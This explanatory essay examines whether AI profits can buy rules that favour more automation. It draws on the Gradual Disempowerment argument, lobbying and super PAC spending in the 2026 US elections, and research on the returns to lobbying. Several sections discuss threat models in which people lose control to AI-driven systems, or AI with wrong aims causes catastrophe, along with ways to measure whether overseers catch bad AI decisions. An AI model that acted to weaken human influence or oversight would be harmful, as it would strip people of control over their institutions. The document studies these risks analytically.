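# How AI profits can fund rules that favour further automation, and whether the process can be reversed

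## The loop in outline

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people used to do for pay. Companies that profit from it can spend part of the profit on politics. If they win rules that make further automation cheaper or less restricted, they profit again and have more to spend on the next campaign. Economists described cycles like this, in which money buys political power that is then used to make more money, well before artificial intelligence (AI) became a political issue. An added worry with AI is that automation may also weaken the workers, taxpayers and voters who would otherwise resist.

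In an invented example of one trip round the loop, an insurer replaces 200 claims handlers with an AI system and saves $12 million a year. It spends $200,000 of that on lobbyists, who ask the state legislature to repeal a rule that a human must review every refused claim. The legislature repeals it, and the insurer replaces the 60 reviewers it had kept only because of the rule. This saves another $3.6 million a year, some of which can fund the next lobbying campaign. Nobody here breaks the law or wants a world run by machines. But the handlers and reviewers no longer pay union dues or income tax from those jobs, and they can no longer threaten to strike.

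The $200,000 is political spending, which means money spent on lobbying, election campaigns, advocacy groups and donations to influence public decisions. Profit can also bring influence without such spending. Zingales (2017) points out in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* that a firm can hint to officials at a job later on, and that the hint is worth only as much as the firm's prospects. At the peak of the 2007–2009 financial crisis, few people trusted such offers from Citigroup, which might not have survived, while JP Morgan's were still credible. A count of dollars spent will miss this kind of influence.

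Zingales calls the general pattern a "Medici vicious circle", after the rich families who took over Italian city-states and ran them for their own commercial ends. His most striking example is the East India Company, which began in 1600 with a 15-year monopoly. It lent the British Treasury £3.2 million in return for an extension, won later renewals by lobbying and bribery, and kept the tea trade until 1833. Zingales doesn't think the circle is inevitable. How far it goes depends on factors outside the market, including the press, the independence of courts and prosecutors, and campaign finance law. Sometimes a company's advantage also becomes obsolete, as the video-rental chain Blockbuster's did when films moved to the internet.

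### When a favourable rule counts as capture

Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public. People allege it far more often than they show it, so the claim that the insurer captured the legislature needs evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for three things: an account of the public interest that could in principle be proved wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

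The insurer clearly acted, and did so intentionally, but it meets only part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. The repeal may have served policyholders if the AI system makes fewer mistakes than tired reviewers did. The legislature may also have been about to repeal the rule anyway. An industry's gain from a rule proves very little, since almost any rule makes somebody richer. Carpenter and Moss admit that researchers using their standard may miss real cases, but they accept that risk because they think false positives are more common.

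They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or starting again. The AI industry's support for a law is therefore a reason to look for the loop, but not proof that it exists.

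### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) places the loop within a much larger argument about how people could lose control of their societies without a sudden AI takeover. It argues that economies, states and cultures now serve human preferences fairly well, but that nothing guarantees they will continue to. On this account, people keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence shrink. It also argues that where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

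The fifth claim is that the economy, state and culture affect one another, creating a loop in which economic power can shape policy and policy can then produce more economic power. In the lay summary of the conference version, *Position*, the same researchers expect companies to use "their growing economic power to shape both policy and public opinion" and to grow richer as a result. Their last claim is that if all these systems drift together, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps to the point of extinction.

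Much of this rests on a distinction between explicit and implicit influence. People exert explicit influence on purpose, by voting for a party or refusing to buy a product. Implicit influence comes from being needed. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and at work whichever party wins. It would have less reason to do so if its revenue came from taxes on AI profits instead, by analogy with rentier states, which depend on income from oil or a similar resource. Human relevance here means the degree to which firms and governments need people's work, taxes, consent or spending, and so have reason to heed them. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because no modern economy has run without needing most of its people.

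The labour share, the portion of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, is a rough measure of one part of the loop. For a single sector, statisticians divide what employers pay for labour by the value of the sector's output. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports the latest record low. The series goes back to 1947, according to GDN Online's report on the first estimate for that quarter, which was 52.9%. The Bureau's *Business Sector* (2026) series shows a further fall in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9%.

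These numbers are easy to overinterpret. The share has been falling for decades, which GDN Online attributes to older forces such as weaker unions and globalisation. A low share also doesn't show that firms need workers less, because an employer can pay people badly and still be unable to do without them.

### Losing ground and losing everything

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment in the economy, culture and the state. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence falls, though their lives may keep improving. Something similar happened to European aristocrats in the industrial revolution, who lost their hold on society as a class but did not necessarily become poorer as individuals. Absolute disempowerment is much worse. In the economy, it means that people can no longer get enough resources to meet their own needs.

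Rising wages would be evidence against absolute disempowerment but almost no evidence about relative disempowerment, because workers can grow richer while the owners of AI systems grow even richer and gain more say over the law.

The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* disputes the last step of the argument. Its author grants that people may stop earning wages but points out that some will still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than half and give the money to people. The author considers it more likely that power will become extremely concentrated among a small number of owners, executives and officials. The author guesses that this outcome, or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims, is about ten times as likely as every human losing power even though developers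 have learned to make AI systems do what people intend.

This seriously weakens the sixth claim but barely affects the fifth, because a loop that leaves a few thousand people in charge is still a loop. The post's author finds the mechanism much more convincing in that form, where markets and competition push most people aside without anyone having to seize anything.

### Why economy, state and culture may fail to correct one another

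Societies have usually used one system to correct another. For example, voters get the state to restrain firms, and journalists or churches shame politicians into acting. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this will keep working.

If AI replaces people in offices, ministries and studios over the same years, human influence weakens in all three, leaving none in which people have enough influence to correct the others. The systems also affect each other. A public that tries to protect jobs through the state will face companies that lobby the same state and buy the same airtime, with money that grows as they automate. A state that needs its citizens less also has less reason to represent them, and AI may give it new ways to shape what they believe and do. That would make it harder for them to organise when they had the most reason to.

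The common cause is the most persuasive of these. Companies' influence on the state is the part of the loop that researchers can check today, and it could turn out to be weak. The Alignment Forum post argues that gradual change also gives people time to respond, because once the problem had begun they would understand it far better, have AI to help them, and have every incentive to act. How reassuring this is depends on how the change affects their power to act in the meantime.

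The loop can arise from ordinary decisions by managers who replace staff to keep up with competitors and officials who prefer the cheaper service. It doesn't require a conspiracy or an AI that seeks power. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) formally models the economic half of the loop. In the model, each firm that lays off workers leaves every other firm with fewer customers, but considers only its own savings. Automating is therefore profitable whatever a firm's rivals do, so firms automate too much and no voluntary agreement to hold back will last.

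The model is simple, with one sector, one period and identical firms. In it, over-automation hurts owners as well as workers, most of all in industries with many small competitors. Owners in those industries would gain from a binding limit on automation, so some might lobby for one, which would work against the loop.

### Four links to test

Kulveit and colleagues argue from mechanism and analogy. They propose ways to track human influence but take no measurements, and they do not estimate how much a dollar of AI profit changes policy. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) restates the loop, in which economic power funds campaigns and regulation determines which sectors stay profitable. It, too, only describes how the loop would work.

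*Disempowerment patterns*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, uses 1.5 million conversations to examine whether an AI's advice distorts individual users' beliefs, values and actions. This is useful to know, but it doesn't measure political effects. Figures on how many people use AI don't help much either because, as the post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* explains, a programmer who lets AI write all the code may have gained control over the work or lost it. The post suggests, among other things, sending human overseers AI decisions that they ought to reject and counting how many they approve.

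A better approach is to break the loop into links and look for evidence on each.

1. Profit to political spending. Firms that gain from automation spend part of the gain on politics, and spend more as it grows. They could instead pay it to shareholders, cut prices or buy more computers.
2. Spending to rules. The money changes what lawmakers and regulators decide. It might instead go to politicians who agreed already, or meet equal money from the other side.
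3. Rules to automation. Under the new rules firms automate more than they otherwise would have. If AI is cheap enough, they may have done it under the old rules too.
4. Automation to weaker counterweights. A counterweight is any group or institution able to block or reverse rules an industry wants, such as a union, the voters, a court or a rival firm. Automation may weaken some of them by lowering human relevance.

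The loop runs from profit to spending, from spending to rules and from rules to automation, and it fails if any one of these links is weak enough. In the insurer's case, the repeal was worth $3.6 million a year. If the $200,000 of lobbying raised the chance of repeal by ten percentage points, the expected gain was $360,000 a year, enough to recover the money in about seven months. If it raised the chance by one point, the expected gain was $36,000 a year, and recovering the money would take more than five years. Even if every link works, the loop can fade if each dollar of automation profit leads to less than a dollar of new profit after a full cycle.

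The loop can run without the link from automation to weaker counterweights, but then the industry can win a rule this year and lose it next year, when the reviewers' union and some angry policyholders campaign to bring back human review. If automation has shrunk the union and made the state less dependent on the policyholders' taxes, that campaign is harder to win, and so are later ones.

The loop can end in lock-in, a state that persists because those who would change it have lost the means to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes permanent disempowerment as people having lost their influence and having no realistic way of getting it back. Dependence on AI does not by itself meet either condition. Lock-in is still possible where elections and parliaments survive, because formal authority can outlast the influence that once went with it.

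## How AI companies spend on politics, and what the 2026 US elections showed

The first link in the loop, from profit to political spending, is the easiest to observe because US law requires companies and campaign groups to disclose much of what they spend. AI companies, their executives and their investors hire lobbyists, fund election campaigns through super PACs, give to nonprofits that can keep their donors secret, and pay for politicians' events. They also give officials technical advice, which campaign filings don't cover.

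### Lobbying

A company that employs lobbyists to press Congress or federal agencies must report each quarter roughly how much it spent and on which subjects. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), adds up these filings for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia, and finds that the three spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026.

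Spending is clearly rising, but estimates of the amount differ. POGO also reports a 23% rise from the second quarter, which implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in that quarter. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, gives second-quarter figures that total only $4.42 million. POGO may be including payments that Stan's figures omit.

Some older technology companies spend more, but their lobbying hasn't grown in the same way. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Stan reports that in the second quarter Meta's spending fell by 15%, and the combined total for a group of large technology companies that included Nvidia was flat at $21.25 million. If lobbying simply followed AI profits, these companies' spending should have risen too.

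Some of the growth in spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is probably normal for young companies setting up in Washington, and some may be defensive. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that the companies spend so much because the public is demanding regulation. If he is right, opposition to AI is driving up political spending, and companies could lobby more when the industry's reputation is worse.

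The totals also include a lot of lobbying that has little to do with replacing workers. OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that their second-quarter lobbying concerned cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. Only part of the $7.5 million can count as an attempt to win rules that favour automation, and the filings don't show how much.

### Super PACs and nonprofits that hide donors

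A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It can buy advertisements that praise or attack candidates but can't give them money, and it must name its donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) traces the growth of such spending to the 2010 Supreme Court decision *Citizens United*. It counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the 2026 midterm elections.

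The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on money in politics, names OpenAI among the donors. But in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI denied having given anything to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, though it did not mention nonprofits. The best-known money with an OpenAI connection came from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million to a super PAC called Leading the Future and described it as a personal gift. The loop works in much the same way whether the money comes from a company or from an executive whom the company has made rich, but a tally of corporate donations would miss the executive's gifts.

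Nonprofits can spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from, so critics call such spending "dark money". Anthropic, however, publicly announced its gift of millions of dollars to a nonprofit with ties to Public First, a network that competes with Leading the Future. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the group from using the money on elections. That condition does less to limit election spending if the gift frees other donors' money for campaigning.

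Money can also become hard to follow after it reaches a super PAC. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Sledge's analysis for the Intercept, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to the Intercept's request for comment.

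### Gifts and advice

Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, and Microsoft gave $750,000, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. At the time, Google was asking for an exemption that would let it train AI models on copyrighted material. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's early spending on the administration clearly gained it influence over policy. That may be right, but a favourable decision after a gift doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because an administration that already liked the industry might have made the same decision without the gift.

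Advice is the hardest channel to measure. Officials writing rules for AI often lack the technical staff to judge what is feasible, and the people who know the systems best tend to work for the companies that sell them. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how the industry might capture it. Fifteen named agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials treat as urgent. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named industry influence over academic research, and nine named control over the information that reaches policymakers. Seven mentioned the prestige of AI companies and their staff, and seven the media.

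Election spending isn't among those six most common answers. The interviews took place before the industry had built its large super PACs, and the numbers measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much policy it changed. Still, the study is a useful corrective to the dollar figures, because a company may gain more by persuading a ministry to worry about one kind of risk and ignore another than by running a season of television advertising. It could do this in good faith.

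### A small share of revenue

The recorded sums are tiny compared with the industry's revenue. The Campaign Legal Center puts American AI revenue at about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, already above $100 billion in 2026. The $180 million in donations equals 0.44% of the 2025 figure and 0.18% of the 2026 figure. Since the donors gave over parts of both years, the fairest comparison is with the two years' combined revenue, of which the donations are about 0.13%. At the third quarter's pace, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would spend $30 million a year on lobbying, or 0.03% of $100 billion.

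These are rough shares of revenue. Political spending would be a larger share of profit, because AI developers spend enormous amounts on computing. Much of the donated money also came from investors, who gave from existing wealth and expect much of their return on AI later. The first link may therefore depend partly on expected profit, in which case the loop can start before automation has paid for itself.

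The donors' recorded $180 million looks even smaller next to the value of the companies involved. The Campaign Legal Center says OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. A rule that raised their combined value by 0.01% would add about $200 million, more than the donors' recorded total. The donors own only part of the two companies, so they would not collect all of that gain. But a lack of money clearly isn't limiting the industry's political spending.

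Concern for reputation may limit AI companies' political spending. Leading the Future had announced that the Brockmans would give $50 million in total. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Brockman told OpenAI staff the couple had no plans to give more than the first $25 million, and apologised for the distraction the group had caused them. Some employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt to block regulation. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, which credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for the reversal. The Guardrails Alliance has an obvious interest in that explanation. Even so, the episode is a small example of the influence people have while their work is needed. OpenAI still needs its engineers, so their objections carry weight that a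 laid-off claims handler's would not.

### The model from cryptocurrency

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fortune (2025) reported when Leading the Future launched that its founders hoped to repeat Fairshake's success. One of Leading the Future's two leaders also worked as a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake. A group using this strategy first builds a very large fund and uses some of it to punish a few candidates who favour strict rules. It then gives smaller sums to friendly or potentially friendly candidates in both parties, most of whom are likely to win anyway.

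In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and crypto sceptic, and spent $10 million opposing Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Both lost, and Fairshake claimed credit for Brown's defeat almost immediately. Whether other politicians believed that claim matters more than whether it was true, because the purpose of attacking one senator is to worry the others.

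The safe bets serve a different purpose. They may buy goodwill from people who will certainly be in Congress, and they make the group look unbeatable. After the 2026 elections a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they had been expected to be. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. (White's categories cover 92 races, so the two counts differ slightly.)

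With that mix of races, a group could lose every competitive contest and still report a win rate of 80%. Ten wins out of 18 is close to what tossing a coin would produce. White finds that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed candidates who lost. But the record in competitive races can mislead too, because a super PAC that picks only the hardest fights may lose most of them and still have moved votes in every one. Win rates also don't show how the same candidates would have done without the money.

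### Leading the Future against Public First

Unlike crypto money, a good deal of AI money went to the side that wants stronger regulation. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wants light regulation under a single national rulebook. This would involve preemption, meaning that federal law would override the states' AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Public First started some months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Besides Anthropic's gift to the associated nonprofit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

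Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats. The parent group collects most of the money and moves it to the arms as races come up. *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* lists American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, as having raised only $250,000 in donations, received $10 million in transfers, and spent $10 million on elections.

Steinhauser's complaint to POGO that all the money is on the side of no regulation is therefore wrong about the elections. But Public First is not a counterweight to automation itself, because Anthropic, like OpenAI, earns money when firms use its systems to do work. A company can support strict safety testing and still be happy for its customers to replace their staff. It might even benefit from rules that only large developers can afford to follow. The two networks disagree about safety and state laws,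 but both could still favour rules that make automation cheaper.

Their largest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York bill to regulate AI. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. These figures total about $23 million, but Sledge puts the total at $21.3 million, about 42% of the $50.7 million that Sledge reports the two networks spent on all primaries.

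Bores lost to Micah Lasher even though Bores's side spent nearly twice as much, a result that fits few simple theories of political money. Leading the Future could claim a defeated opponent, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the position it disliked remained. Bores argued in an interview with the Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue. A losing candidate might be expected to say that, but Sledge also suggests that the race pushed the industry to keep a lower public profile.

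Results in other primaries were just as mixed. By June, Leading the Future had entered nearly 30 races, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that candidates who favoured safety rules were "far from silenced". In March, Juliana Stratton won the Democratic Senate nomination in Illinois although Fairshake spent more than $10 million against her. Fortune (2026) described the results of AI and crypto money in the state's House primaries as mixed.

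### The November results

According to White's tally, cited by Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle. Very little of it went to the contests that decided control of Congress. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. It had $34 million across its network in October and finished with just over $20 million left.

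Leading the Future had raised over $100 million by June, according to Axios. If that figure counts money received and not promises, the group must have spent more than $80 million. All AI super PACs together spent $79 million on congressional races, including the $15 million Public First spent for Bores, so at most $64 million of that came from Leading the Future. It therefore spent at least about $16 million on other things, which could include state politics, staff and general advertising.

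Its largest expenditure on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had made the industry a campaign issue by nicknaming her "Data Center Darline".

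White's race-by-race account shows how AI money fared elsewhere. It includes two groups outside the main networks: Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, and the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger regulation.

| Race | AI spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
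| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Hinson lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), in the primary | Ricketts won |
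| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against Buckhout, in the general election | Buckhout lost |

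White's main finding, the day after the vote, was that the side with crypto and AI backing had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. This figure is weak evidence about AI because more than $64 million of it came from crypto groups in a single race, the one in Ohio that returned Sherrod Brown to the Senate.

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats also won control of Congress. Most of the AI money in close November races had gone to Republicans, many of whom would have lost with or without it. The swing towards Democrats also helps explain Public First's success against Evans in Colorado. A fair test of the money's effect would compare Republicans who had AI money with similar Republicans who did not.

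AI money was not the only big money to lose. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reports that Elon Musk's choice lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. But a proposed wealth tax in California was trailing in the count the next day, so the results did not all go against the rich.

Votes on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI systems run on, show public feeling more directly. Voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day, Stan reports, and a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found 70% of Americans opposed to one in their area. A party swing can't easily explain 40 out of 41. Selection might explain some of it, since places where opponents are already organised are more likely to hold a vote. The objections are also mostly about the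 environment and quality of life, so someone who votes against a data centre may have no view on whether an insurer should automate its claims. The motive may not matter much for the loop, though, because if enough places refuse the buildings, computing becomes scarcer and automation costs more.

### How the industry read it

A month before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in an interview with Politico that AI companies' spending on candidates was clearly not working. The Russian site ИноСМИ published a translation of the interview as *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026). Altman did not expect political money to make people like the technology more, and thought the industry should deal with the problems that worried them.

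This admission is striking because OpenAI's president had been one of Leading the Future's largest donors. But Altman had an interest in making it, since he was trying to put some distance between OpenAI and the investors who spend money to block strict rules. OpenAI's lobbyists had increasingly joined Anthropic's in supporting new safety requirements. Altman was also talking mainly about the public's attitude to AI, and spending can get a bill dropped even if it doesn't make the industry popular.

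Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The losses in South Carolina and North Carolina fit that description. But most of the Republicans backed by either side of the industry's fight lost, and Public First had itself spent $15 million on a losing candidate in New York. Leading the Future had backed likely winners, so it could lose its biggest contest and still have many friends in the new Congress. White describes the crypto and AI industries as reluctant to admit that the competitive races had gone badly, and Fairshake's 92% is the clearest example.

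### Influence without winning elections

The elections are good evidence that AI money could not reliably get candidates elected in a bad year for their party. Whether the money changes laws is much less clear from these results, because a donor can benefit from spending without winning a close race.

One way a super PAC can influence legislation is through fear of its spending. If a legislator quietly drops an AI bill to avoid an $8 million advertising campaign, the election results don't show it and the super PAC keeps its money. On this view, the money left in Leading the Future's account could matter more than the money it spent, provided the threat is credible. White argues that Fairshake's influence depends heavily on lawmakers being afraid of it, and that Brown's return gives them much less to fear. Bores's defeat suggests that lawmakers do have reason to fear AI super PACs, though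 they would also notice that a rival network was willing to spend $15 million defending him.

Donations may also give companies access to politicians. A donation to a senator who was always going to win can't change the result, but it may get a lobbyist a meeting. The election results don't show whether this happened, but it would be most likely in the safe seats where Leading the Future spent most of its general election money.

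Primaries may also be a better place to spend than general elections. Fewer people vote in them, and party labels can't guide the choice because all the candidates usually belong to the same party. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it (about 64%) backed winners, a much higher share than in close races in November. In a safe district the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, so an industry that wins there can do well even when the general election goes against it. But the crypto groups may have done better in primaries because they picked stronger candidates there. And in New York the two AI networks spent heavily on a primary fight, and neither got quite what it wanted.

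If victories are treated as proof that money works, and defeats as proof that it works in secret, no election could count as evidence against the loop. The claim about fear, however, can be tested. If fear of these groups was holding lawmakers back, more of them should be willing to sponsor strict AI bills in the Congress that meets in January 2027, especially those who have just watched Brown win. If they aren't, either they still fear the groups or fear was never what stopped them.

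## What research finds political spending buys

The second link in the loop runs from political spending to rules. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies spend so little on politics if money buys policy. American campaigns cost about $200 million that year, while the government spending and regulation supposedly for sale were worth hundreds of billions. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found a similar gap in 2000, when candidates, parties and organisations spent $3 billion on the national elections and the federal government spent $2 trillion.

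The US sugar industry is an extreme example. In 1985 its political action committees (PACs), which collect donations and pass them on to candidates, gave about $192,000. One economist estimated that without this money the House of Representatives would have narrowly voted to end the sugar subsidy. The subsidy survived and brought the industry more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for every dollar donated.

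A return like that is hard to believe, because other companies would have noticed it and donated more. Yet 40% of the 500 largest US companies had no PAC, and only 4% of PAC donations to congressional candidates came close to the legal limit of $10,000. Either companies were passing up billions of dollars or donations bought much less than the sugar figures suggest.

Ansolabehere and colleagues think donations buy little influence. They surveyed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress, and in about three-quarters of the tests donations had no detectable effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They also examined how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most two points on a 100-point scale, while a change of party was associated with more than 30. When they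 compared each member only with his or her own record in other years, the association with donations disappeared. Companies had probably been giving to members who already agreed with them.

Most of the money came from individuals, about 21 million people giving an average of $115 each. Ansolabehere and colleagues think these people give to politics much as they give to charity. Companies' motives are less clear. They may earn a modest return on small donations, pay for access to busy legislators, or help elect politicians who share their views. PACs may also pool donations that nobody would make alone, and some executives may enjoy mixing with famous politicians. Free riding could also keep total donations down, since a company that wins a rule for its whole industry shares the gain with rivals that paid nothing.

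This argument relies partly on the idea that small donors protect politicians from companies, because a candidate who needs more money can raise it in gifts of about $100. That part is weaker now that super PACs exist. It would take more than 217,000 donors, each giving the average amount from 2000, to match one of the $25 million gifts to Leading the Future. Studies of votes also miss bills that legislators dropped before a vote.

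### A $220 return on a tax holiday

Interest groups spend far more on lobbying than on PAC donations, about ten times as much in 1997 and 1998. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) gives the best-known estimate of what lobbying earns. At the time, US companies could delay paying US tax on foreign profits until they brought the money home. A 2004 law offered them a one-time cut in the rate, from 35% to at most 5.25%. Companies had to disclose how much they brought back, so the researchers could work out how much the law saved each one. According to a news report quoted by Tax Research UK, 93 large companies spent $283 million lobbying for the cut and saved more than $62 billion, about $220 for each dollar spent.

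The researchers chose a law that had passed, so their result may not reflect the average return on lobbying, which includes failed attempts. The insurer in the invented example spent $200,000 to repeal a rule and saved $3.6 million a year, a first-year return of $18 per dollar. If nine other insurers had each spent the same amount in other states and lost, the ten together would have got back $1.80 per dollar that year. A study of only the winner would overstate the average return tenfold. Mazza acknowledged to The Christian Science Monitor, in *Why do firms lobby?* (2009), that nobody knows whether the tax holiday's return is normal, because researchers can rarely estimate the direct benefit of lobbying.

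Even for a winner, the average return is a poor guide to what the next dollar would earn. The early lobbying may have persuaded Congress, and the last few million dollars may have added nothing. The holiday was also open to every company with profits abroad. *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009) reports that 843 companies used it, so most can't have been among the 93. A company that left the lobbying to others would probably have received the same tax cut for free.

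In *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014) tried to estimate how much tax companies saved for each extra dollar they spent on lobbying. Companies with more money abroad had more reason to lobby and more to gain, so simply comparing companies would mix the effect of lobbying with the effects of size and foreign profits. To account for this, the researchers used the politics of the member of Congress to whom each company had given most. A company with a conservative ally can lobby less because that member already favours lower taxes. For the median company, each extra dollar of lobbying was associated with about $32 in tax savings. The figure was about $7 when they used total spending instead of the increase over the previous two years.

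The $32 estimate is shaky because the ally's politics predicted increases in lobbying too weakly to pass a standard statistical test, which the $7 estimate passes. Both compare companies under a law that had already been enacted, so neither measures how much a dollar of lobbying raised the chance of enactment. Chen and colleagues also allowed for tax companies had already paid abroad, which left the median company saving about 8 cents per dollar brought home, compared with a headline cut of nearly 30 cents. That difference may explain some of the gap between $220 and the lower figures.

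A lobbyist's connections seem to matter a great deal. De Figueiredo and Silverman's *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* estimates that universities earned $11 to $17 in federal grants for each dollar of lobbying if their senator sat on the committee that allocates spending. Universities with no senator or representative on either chamber's committee earned roughly nothing from lobbying.

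Share prices offer another measure, and they should reflect lobbying's failures as well as its successes, because investors value a company's whole lobbying operation. When the lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to bribing politicians in January 2006, lobbyists in general came under scrutiny and lost some of their influence. Borisov, Goldman and Gupta (2014) report in *The corporate value of (corrupt) lobbying* that for each extra $100,000 a company had spent on lobbying over the previous three years, it lost about $1.2 million in value around the time of the plea. That implies $12 of company value per dollar of lobbying, though they suspect that unethical practices produced some of it.

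Other studies of share prices are less favourable to lobbying. *Is lobbying valuable* describes a study of 1,114 large companies, which found that political spending was associated with lower market value, perhaps because companies in trouble lobby more. In *Follow the money*, Grotteria (2024) finds that investors demand an extra return of 6–8% a year to hold shares in companies that lobby heavily, because those companies' government contracts depend on who holds power. This makes capital more expensive for them and reduces their incentive to do research, so lobbying could slow their innovation.

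### Tiny changes in the odds

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2016) tracks 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008, including those that failed, to avoid studying only successes. Congress enacted 45 of them. The paper tracks policies instead of whole bills because a policy can fail in one bill and pass in another, as a solar power tax credit did when it failed with an energy bill and then passed in the bank bailout. Energy companies and their associations spent about $608 million on lobbying in those two years.

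On average, the lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000. Yet Kang estimates that it brought average returns of 137–152% after subtracting the cost, because the policies were worth so much to the groups lobbying over them. The average policy was worth about $802 million to the coal group, which spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied over. The group therefore needed to change a policy's chance by less than 0.04 percentage points to break even.

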